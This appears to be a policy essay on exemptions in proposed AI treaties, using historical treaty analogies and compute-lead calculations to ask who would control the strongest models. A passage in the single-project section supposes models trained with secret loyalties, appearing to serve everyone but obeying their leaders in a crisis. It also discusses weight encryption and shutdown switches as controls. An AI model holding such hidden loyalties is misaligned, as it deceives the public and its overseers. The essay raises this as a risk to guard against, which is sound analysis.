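The 1946 whaling convention let each government issue permits for killing whales "for purposes of scientific research" and decide how many could be killed and under what conditions. The permit holder could sell the meat. The exception mattered little until the members of the International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. Over 18 years, its whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales.

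In 2005 Japan started a second programme, JARPA II, which roughly doubled the target for minke whales to 850 a year and added 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. The commission's scientists could comment on proposed permits but could not refuse them. Australia took Japan to court in 2010. According to ASIL's *Australia v. Japan*, Japan argued that the judges had no power to assess the character of its permits.

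According to the International Court of Justice's summary of its ruling, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), whether a hunt is for scientific research cannot depend simply on the view of the government that permits it. The judges asked whether Japan had designed and carried out its whaling programme in a way that was reasonable for its stated aims. They did not try to define good science or guess at officials' motives.

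Several details of the whaling programme counted against Japan. It had not studied whether researchers could kill fewer whales and rely more on other methods. It kept its target of 850 minke whales even though its fleet caught only 103 in one season, and it said the smaller catches still gave useful results. The programme had no end date. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned the programme's objectives. The judges voted twelve to four that the permits were not for scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them.

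*Top UN court orders Japan to end Antarctic whale hunt* (Hennop, 2014) reported that Japan promised to obey the order but did not rule out further hunts. In 2015 Japan began a new Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, and excluded disputes over living marine resources from the court's jurisdiction. It left the whaling commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, though it stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

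This is the clearest warning for a treaty that would exempt AI "safety research". Researchers learn something about safety from almost any large training run, so a government could honestly use the label for a run it wanted mainly for other reasons. Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General decides whether a carve-out is safe, which is better than leaving the decision to the applicant's government, but the draft lacks tests like the court's. An AI treaty could require an applicant to explain why a smaller run would not answer the research question, to publish results that inspectors can compare with the plan, and to apply again after a fixed period.

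The ruling also found that selling meat did not by itself make the whaling unscientific, but that Japan could not fund the research by killing more whales than the research needed. A joint laboratory that sold access to its models would need the same rule.

An AI treaty with such an exemption would also need an independent reviewer to judge each training run before it started. The court ruled on JARPA II more than eight years after the program began, when the whalers had already finished several seasons. A minke population can recover from a few bad permits, but the drafters fear that a single bad training run could do the world irreversible harm.

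### Five permitted nuclear powers

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, allows five members to have nuclear weapons and forbids all other members from having them. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition, and no country can qualify through a later test.

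Other governments saw the unfairness at once. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) traces the treaty's disarmament clause to their fear of being stuck in second-class status indefinitely. That clause, Article VI, commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline or numerical target. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, four countries opposed it and 21 abstained. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, lists India, Brazil and even France among the abstainers.

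The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons accepted few limits in return. The treaty requires inspections only in the other states and allows the five to build more and better weapons. Each of the five can also block any amendment. The world's stock of warheads continued to grow until the mid-1980s. It has since fallen by more than four fifths, mostly through American and Russian decisions and treaties separate from this one.

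The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to expire or come up for renewal after 25 years, which gave the members without nuclear weapons one strong source of leverage. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, so they could no longer threaten to let it lapse. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined it.

Despite this resentment, the NPT has probably done a lot of good. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2026 only nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining in 1991. An unequal exception can evidently last if most states care more about stopping new weapons than about removing old ones.

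It would be harder to get the same acceptance for AI. Most countries can manage without nuclear weapons, and the NPT promises them help with peaceful nuclear technology. A country without a strong model could fall behind in medicine, industry and defence. The 1967 date was also easy to apply because other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from far away. A training run leaves much less evidence of when it happened.

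If drafters attach a promise to a privilege for existing models, they could make the promise more specific than Article VI. For example, the owners might have to give members access to their models by a certain date or lose the right to run them.

### A battleship that was nearly finished

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the great powers scrap all their unfinished battleships and build no new ones for ten years. Britain, the United States and Japan would each keep one recent ship. Japan would keep the *Nagato* and scrap its sister ship, the *Mutsu*.

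The Americans counted the *Mutsu* as unfinished. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, the Japanese delegates replied that it had entered service a few weeks earlier and that schoolchildren had helped pay for it. When Japan would not give way, Hughes insisted that the United States and Britain must have something to match.

The agreed terms are in the UK Treaty Series' *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924).

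| Country | Newer ships it gained | Older ships it gave up in return |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | The *Mutsu*, 33,800 tons | Extra scrapping of older ships |
| United States | Two nearly finished ships, 65,200 tons together | Two ships, 40,000 tons together |
| Britain | Two entirely new ships, up to 70,000 tons together | Four ships, 91,500 tons together |

New American and British ships added 135,200 tons, and the ships they replaced had totaled 131,500, so the two countries' combined tonnage hardly changed. But the new ships were far better than the old ones, so a limit on total tonnage missed most of the deal's effect. A treaty that let AI developers exchange several old models for one new model trained with the same total compute would have the same problem.

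Britain also benefited from four very large ships that barely existed, which it had ordered shortly before the conference. According to the history site Navy General Board, historians agree that Britain ordered them to have something to bargain with, and the treasury never meant to pay for them. The negotiators still counted all four as British sacrifices. A company or government could similarly announce a huge training run before an AI treaty to have something to bargain with.

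The treaty's negotiators foresaw that navies might rebuild the old ships they kept. Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, New Zealand's official report, explains that the limits on reconstruction were meant to prevent evasion. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship, about 9 per cent of the *Mutsu*'s tonnage. With a few exceptions, it could not change the main guns or side armour. The MIRI draft similarly limits post-training to 2 per cent of M's original training compute, but the effect of extra training is much harder to predict than that of extra deck armour.

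Another exception had much larger consequences. No aircraft carrier could exceed 27,000 tons, but each country could build two of up to 33,000 tons within its total carrier allowance. To save money, it could build them from hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The US Navy notes that this encouraged countries to convert them. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*.

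Even the size of these ships depended on how displacement was defined. According to the Naval Historical Center, an April 1922 design had a normal displacement of 38,830 tons but only 33,000 tons by the treaty's method. The finished carriers displaced about 36,000 tons by that method, and the US Navy covered the excess with the separate 3,000-ton allowance for protecting existing ships.

Japan used the same clause to make the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*, both of which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The negotiators were worried mainly about battleships and let navies reuse the hulls for carriers, which seemed less important. A treaty that lets owners put old AI models to new uses could fail in the same way if a use that nobody now considers dangerous turns out to be.

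The Washington treaty limited battleships quite effectively for more than a decade, although it had no inspectors. A battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that spies can watch. To scrap one, a navy had to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target, and had to make it unfit for war within six months. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the treaty ended two years later.

### Late destruction of chemical weapons

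States that already had chemical weapons when they joined the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* could keep them temporarily but had to destroy them on a fixed schedule. They had to destroy 1 per cent of the most dangerous category within three years of the treaty taking effect, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and everything within ten. The final deadline was therefore April 2007, with a possible extension of five years.

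Russia and the United States, which had by far the largest stocks, missed both dates. Russia had trouble paying for the work, and many Americans living near the storage sites objected to burning the weapons there. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline.

Other members complained, but the treaty survived. Inspectors watched the destruction, so everyone could see that the stocks were shrinking and that the delays were not simply a way to keep the weapons. The smallpox deadline provided no similar evidence of progress, because its only target was complete destruction, and members could postpone that without destroying anything in the meantime.

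Model weights are easier to destroy than chemical weapons, but their destruction is harder to verify. The owner of M could delete it in seconds at almost no cost, so there would be no excuse for a sixteen-year delay. Inspectors who watched a tonne of nerve agent burn knew that tonne no longer existed, but deleting M would leave any hidden copies intact. An AI treaty could still set stages for things that people can count, such as moving chips into monitored data centres or closing public access to an old model.

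### Why some exceptions held

| Exception | Limit on quantity | Inspection | End date | Who judged the purpose? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chemical facilities | One tonne per state | Yes | None | Mainly the state | Held |
| Smallpox laboratories | Two sites | Every two years | 1999, then postponed | WHO | Held, with resentment |
| Whaling permits | Set by each government | Scientific review only | None | The government, until the court ruled | Abused |
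| Five nuclear powers | None | Required only for other members | None | Nobody | Held, with resentment |
| Old battleships | Named ships and total tonnage | None | Gradual replacement | Not needed | Held until Japan left |
| Old chemical weapons | Declared stocks | Yes | 2007, then 2012 | Not needed | Destroyed late |

A firm limit on quantity seems to have helped most, because people could argue about whether a state had exceeded it without arguing about the state's intentions. An outside judge was most important for whaling, where the permit system had no firm limit and depended entirely on purpose. Inspection made other countries more patient when a state missed deadlines.

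None of these agreements ended an exception by its deadline. Deadlines worked best for old chemical weapons, which had little military value left and were destroyed in stages under inspection. An exception for an AI laboratory would be safer if it lapsed automatically unless members agreed to renew it, because the countries that benefited could not then extend it just by blocking a decision.

Six cases are too few to prove any of this. The wording of a clause may also matter less than how badly people want what it exempts. Few governments wanted a tonne of nerve agent for anything but defence, so they had little reason to cheat. The five nuclear powers valued their weapons highly and have kept them for over half a century. Powerful AI models would be valuable to both armies and businesses, so drafters should expect much more pressure on their exceptions than the chemical treaty has faced.

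A limit on quantity is also hard to apply to something people can copy. Negotiators in 1922 could list every battleship by name and know that an eleventh Japanese one would take years to build. A list of permitted models would not show how many copies existed or who had them. Chips are more like battleships because inspectors can count them. A treaty that lets owners keep using an old model could therefore specify how many chips they may run it on and in which data centres.

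## How large a lead would the exceptions leave, and who would control it?

An exempt laboratory, or a company with a strong existing model, would have a model that nobody else could lawfully train. Its lead would last until ordinary developers could make an equally capable model within the cap, which better training methods should eventually let them do.

### How long rivals would need to catch up

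Suppose the stronger model took R times as much training compute as the cap allows, and algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of g every year. After t years, a model trained at the cap is as capable as one that needed g^t times as much compute at the start. Rivals catch up when g^t equals R, which takes

t = ln R / ln g

years. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year for g. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold.

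| Stronger model | Cap on rivals | Ratio of compute | Years to catch up at threefold a year | Years at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, 5×10^24 FLOP | 10^24 (MIRI draft) | 5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Old model, 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 (MIRI draft) | 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Joint laboratory's model, 2.5×10^25 FLOP | 10^23 (TAISC draft) | 250 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Old model, 10^26 FLOP | 10^23 (TAISC draft) | 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

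If the TAISC draft let companies keep their old models, its joint laboratory might start out behind those companies. The laboratory's ceiling is a quarter of 10^26 FLOP, so with threefold gains each year it would need about 15 months to match a company's old model of 10^26 FLOP.

The leading companies now have models trained with roughly 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually guessed higher.

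Anthropic's strongest models may still have taken more compute. In a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Vladimir Nesov guessed that the pre-training run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 would take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. If the MIRI draft took effect after that run, the model's lead would be 6.7 years at a threefold annual rate or 4.1 years at a sixfold rate. Delaying agreement on the treaty by a few months could therefore add about two years to the leader's advantage.

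It is hard to say how much power a four-year lead would give anyone. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good scale on which every extra point means the same improvement. A 100-fold difference in compute might barely matter for drafting letters but determine whether a model can run a research project by itself.

### Would developers under a cap improve as quickly?

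Both estimates of g come from years in which companies could train models as large as they could afford. Some methods help mainly in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example about mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token. In the example, this design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. A developer who had to stay below 10^23 FLOP would get only part of that gain.

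Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress at a very small scale. They took one published model design and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different pairings of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, ordinary developers would need 8.7 years to match the TAISC laboratory's first model. The experiment covered only pre-training and public methods, so a good company could probably do better.

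Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score on its general capability index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks this autumn studying research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. If efficiency also rose twice as fast for capped developers, all the times in the table would halve.

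That is unlikely, because Anthropic's researchers can test their ideas on far more chips than a capped developer would probably have. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because the company has probably also expanded the compute it uses for experiments. Tadepalli uses an equation by Ryan Greenblatt:

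rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a treaty cut the compute for experiments by 90 per cent and labour stayed the same, progress would slow to about 35 per cent of its earlier pace, so the five years in the table would become 14.

### Why the laboratory's lead might never shrink

The formula gives the time rivals need to match a single model. This suits an old model, because its owner may improve it only within limits, but a joint laboratory would keep training new ones. If the TAISC laboratory trained a model at its ceiling every year, and everyone had the same methods, ordinary developers would stay about five years behind.

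Secrecy would make the gap grow. If the laboratory's methods improve by a factor of a each year and everyone else's by a factor of b, the lead after t years is

R × (a / b)^t.

If the laboratory improves threefold a year and outsiders, who never see its best research, improve only twofold, its lead grows from 250-fold to about 1,900-fold in five years. Outsiders would then need 11 years to reach the level the laboratory had already attained. MAGIC's lead could easily grow this way, because it would vet its research before sharing it.

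A research ban also protects whoever is ahead. If the MIRI draft's ban slowed efficiency gains to a tenth of their threefold-a-year pace, rivals would need 42 years to match a 10^26 FLOP model. Lowering the cap as methods improve has a similar effect. If efficiency rises threefold in a year and the parties cut the cap to a third, the best new model allowed is no better than the best one allowed the year before, so the old model keeps its lead.

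A treaty therefore can't rely on competition to remove the lead, because rivals would catch up only if the limits on capability were failing. If drafters want to keep those limits and avoid an unacceptable concentration of power, they have to decide who controls the strongest models and who may use them.

### Companies and countries with the best old models

Under the MIRI draft, the strongest permitted models would belong mainly to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a few Chinese companies some months behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A global cap would stop that competitor from catching up in the usual way, by training a larger model. It would have to wait for better methods, which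 the treaty also tries to prevent.

Customers could still switch to published models, but weaker companies could no longer catch up by training a new model. Today a company that falls six months behind can recover with its next model, but under the treaty the company with the second-best model on the cut-off date might stay second for decades.

The number of owners could fall but could hardly rise, because a rich company could buy a struggling rival and its old models, and no newcomer could train a replacement. Owners would also keep collecting records of what their customers need, and could use them in the limited further training the draft allows.

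Compute alone may understate the most efficient company's advantage. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes his company trains models more efficiently than its peers, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish could not see the other companies' figures. If Anthropic got twice as much capability from each operation as its peers, its lead would be about seven months longer, assuming threefold annual growth.

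Governments could limit these advantages without deleting the models. They could require owners to sell access to all customers on equal terms, limit prices, and forbid the owners of the strongest models from merging. Economists' common objection to price limits, that they discourage companies from investing in something better, is weaker here because the treaty already forbids the main investment in question.

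Military use is a harder problem because the MIRI draft restricts training much more than use, so armed forces could go on using AI. The United States and China could give their militaries the strongest existing models while every other member gave up the right to train anything comparable. The understanding from Shenzhen about keeping humans involved in major military decisions would not prevent this.

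### Who decides under the MIRI draft?

The United States and China, which have the best existing models, would also run the treaty. They start as the only members of its Executive Council, and each has a veto. The vetoes protect the two countries from each other but do much less for everyone else. Either government could block a carve-out that would help an Indian company compete with American and Chinese ones. If the two governments agreed on a rule that kept other countries' companies behind their own, no third country could stop them. The council may invite selected countries to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may expand, but they leave its membership to negotiation. They defend the small council on the grounds that it can change the rules quickly.

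The inspection rules give the same two countries an information advantage. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a model with 5×10^22 FLOP, for example, would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away and requires the technical body to log access to the data, but an inspector could still remember a clever method. Brazil's inspectors would have no equivalent right to approve American or Chinese runs.

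The technical body's Director-General could serve a second four-year term, but the council could recall them early. Since council decisions need consensus, either the United States or China could apparently keep a friendly Director-General in office against the other's wishes. China could still veto the Director-General's decisions, which would limit the damage.

### Laboratories modelled on CERN and Intelsat

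A joint laboratory needs more rules than a body that only inspects and licenses, because it would own the strongest models as well as decide who may train them. Proposals often use CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a template. Each of its member states has one vote, and its founding convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results.

Giving each member country one vote would prevent any single country from controlling an AI laboratory, though the United States and China would probably refuse to let small states outvote them. Publishing the laboratory's research would also be riskier than publishing physics results, because a better training method could help anyone with chips make more capable AI. MAGIC's secrecy would avoid this problem but would leave most members uninformed about the laboratory's work.

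*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a different precedent. Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought expects AGI to have mostly commercial uses, so it considers Intelsat a better comparison than CERN or the Manhattan Project. The United States held about 61 per cent of the votes when Intelsat began in 1964, and its share fell as other countries joined.

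Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a detailed plan with a draft treaty. The aim is very different from MIRI's, since the project would eventually build superintelligence. Members would need permission to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI draft's cap. At the efficiency rates used above, a project that trained a model with 10^28 FLOP would lead them by 2.1 or 1.3 years. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work, and members would own it in these proportions:

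| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, free of charge | 10% |
| Other countries and companies that invest | 23% |

Votes are allocated by ownership, but companies get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or limiting the aims it may pursue, need two thirds of the votes. The plan's outline also requires six of the nine founding countries to agree, but the draft treaty text omits this rule.

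The omission could let the United States make even major decisions by itself. If companies bought the entire 23 per cent that is for sale, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes. The American 52 per cent would then amount to 67.5 per cent of the votes, just above two thirds, unless the treaty counted the companies' shares in the total. The drafters could prevent the United States from deciding alone by writing the founders' rule into the treaty.

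### Keys, switches and dismissal

Forethought proposes safeguards besides voting, because a government that hosts the laboratory could ignore a vote. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. The weights would be encrypted, if this proves technically feasible, so that nobody could read them without the agreement of six founders.

A standard technique called secret sharing could do this. The key to the weights becomes one point on a curve, described by a polynomial of degree five, and each founder receives a different point. Any six founders could combine their points to work out the curve and recover the key, but five points reveal nothing about it. The United States could not unlock the weights alone, and it might object that six other founders could do so without its consent.

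Encryption protects a stored model better than a running one. Chips normally need the weights in readable form to run the model, so someone who controls the building may be able to copy them. Forethought therefore wants every data centre to have a shutdown switch, with access for the leaders of all nine founders. This would help if the United States tried to seize the project, but a government could also misuse the switch. If each government had a 2 per cent chance a year of doing so (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would is about 17 per cent a year.

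Removing bad leaders would be difficult. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include dismissing the head of the project, so this would need only a simple majority, and the United States could protect or dismiss the head as it liked. Choosing the company that does the work is on the list and takes two thirds of the votes. Replacing that company presumably would too, so a company with US support could probably keep the contract even if every other member lost confidence in it.

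### What would countries outside the project get?

A country that does not join the Forethought plan can still be in good standing if it stays below the compute limit and does not attack members. It would then get cheap but restricted use of the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would lose these benefits and could not trade in AI products with members.

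Forethought's proposal offers developing countries something more specific than MAGIC's promise to share benefits, but it would give them hardly any influence. Half of the free 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and the other half according to population. If every country qualified, India, with over a sixth of the world's people, would receive about 0.9 per cent. Only countries that provided more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board. Forethought acknowledges that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making all the decisions.

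The members would also vote on whether an outsider was in good standing. A country whose hospitals relied on the project's models would have reason to hesitate before opposing the United States on other issues. The promise about sovereignty is similarly weak, because the project would have the world's strongest AI and nobody outside it could enforce the promise.

China could join by investing but would not be a founder, since Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. It would need permission for its largest training runs and would hold a minority share in a project that the American government mostly controlled. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would give China a veto. Xi has asked for joint work on safety, but it is hard to see why China would choose the Intelsat arrangement unless it expected to lose the race badly. If China stayed out, the project could become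 a competitor in the race it was meant to end.

More members could also make the technology harder to keep secret. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project with many countries could stop the technology from spreading, and thought this might be reason enough to reject the idea. Splitting the keys would help protect the weights, but it would not stop a scientist from taking a training method home.

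### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the United States and its allies combined their AI work. It tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power, but describes the question as very uncertain.

Competition limits the power of AI companies in several ways that would disappear under a single project. Rival companies have the expertise to notice when one of them misbehaves and a good reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models at reasonable prices to keep their customers. A single project could keep its strongest models for itself, which would leave the rest of the world weaker. It would probably also work more closely with the American government, which would then have fewer independent companies to contend with.

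In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power. Its leaders might train the models to have secret loyalties, so that they appeared to serve everyone but obeyed the leaders in a crisis. With no comparable laboratory elsewhere, few outsiders would know enough to detect this.

Good rules could reduce the danger. For example, they could require a project to let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and bar it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But Forethought points out that a company in a competitive market has to serve its customers to survive, while a monopoly does so only as long as somebody enforces the rules. A project with enormous power might stop following them.

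A single project would have two main advantages. First, its members would not race each other, though Forethought thinks regulation could also slow a race between companies, and that competition sometimes makes companies more careful. Second, it might be easier to guard, because one laboratory has fewer security systems that can fail than five do, and it can afford better ones. But it would be a more valuable target, and a thief who got in could take everything at once. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined.

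Forethought's 2026 plan is more favourable to a central project, partly because several governments would share control. It tentatively prefers the project to an American government project, regulated private companies and a UN project, though its author still worries about bureaucracy and the abuse of power. Shared control makes it less likely that one president or company director will end up in charge, but it helps much less if one member has 52 per cent of the votes.

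Neither paper compares a joint laboratory with a global cap that exempts nobody. Such a cap would also prevent a race, but without giving anyone a monopoly on the strongest new models. To justify the exemption, the laboratory's research would have to be worth that extra concentration of power.

### Does the present course concentrate power more?

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the tools their agreement needs, such as central sites for AI chips and lists of AI researchers. They argue that the present course is much more dangerous. A private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if the company can make the system obey, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. The agreement would prevent anyone from having that power and give governments time to prepare for it.

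This is a strong argument for the MIRI draft if superintelligence is fairly near and somebody could control it. The owners of today's models are already powerful, but much less so than the owners of a superintelligence would be. The figure of one to ten people is a guess about company directors and perhaps a few officials. A government might well take over the project before it was finished, but that would not necessarily spread control more widely.

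The argument is much weaker for a joint laboratory that is free to continue towards superintelligence. If MAGIC succeeded, a small number of directors and governments would control the result. There might be more than ten of them, and they would answer to several countries, which is an improvement. But they would have no rival laboratory to limit what they did, whereas several companies are now close to the frontier.

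If a treaty based on the MIRI draft collapsed, the governments hosting its registered chip sites would know exactly where the chips were and could seize them within hours. Most countries would have few chips to seize. Scher and colleagues suggest that international control, narrow powers and openness would reduce the risk of abuse, but some of these protections would end with the treaty.

### Tests for a draft

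Negotiators could begin by deciding how long a lead they would tolerate. If the longest acceptable lead is T years, the largest acceptable ratio between the ceiling and the cap is

R = g^T.

For a lead of two years, the ratio is 9 if methods improve threefold a year and 36 if they improve sixfold. The slower rate is the safer assumption, because a lead lasts longer when methods improve slowly. At that rate, the TAISC draft, which has a cap of 10^23 FLOP, would have to lower its laboratory's ceiling from 2.5×10^25 to 9×10^23 FLOP to keep the lead to two years. A laboratory with so little compute could hardly study the most capable models, so its supporters would have to argue for a longer lead or a higher cap for everyone.

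This table applies that test, at threefold a year, and four others to the two proposals with the most detailed rules on control.

| Test | MIRI draft | Forethought's 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is no longer than two years | Passes for M, fails for an old model of 10^26 FLOP | Fails, because the project's training runs have no upper limit |
| No government can deploy the strongest model alone | Fails, because the United States and China can each use their own companies' old models | Passes only if the treaty text includes the founders' rule |
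| Members can dismiss the head against the wishes of the most powerful member | Fails, because both the United States and China must agree | Fails, because the United States has a majority |
| Other countries have secure access to the strongest models | Fails, because it guarantees none | Passes in part, because the members decide who qualifies |
| Independent reviewers see all the evidence | Passes in part, because the required approval comes only from American and Chinese inspectors | Fails, because it provides for no such reviewers |

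Most of these failures are easy to correct in the text of the drafts. The MIRI draft could let two thirds of all members dismiss the Director-General. The Forethought plan could define good standing by a short list of violations and let an independent court decide whether a country had committed one. The great powers would resist such changes because each one would take away some of the control that would persuade them to join.

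Secrecy makes independent review difficult even when everybody agrees to the review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. A joint laboratory would have at least as much reason to keep its methods secret, and the public could not check its claims against those of a competitor. The treaty would have to let reviewers chosen by every member government, including those without a veto, read the original evidence on the laboratory's premises.
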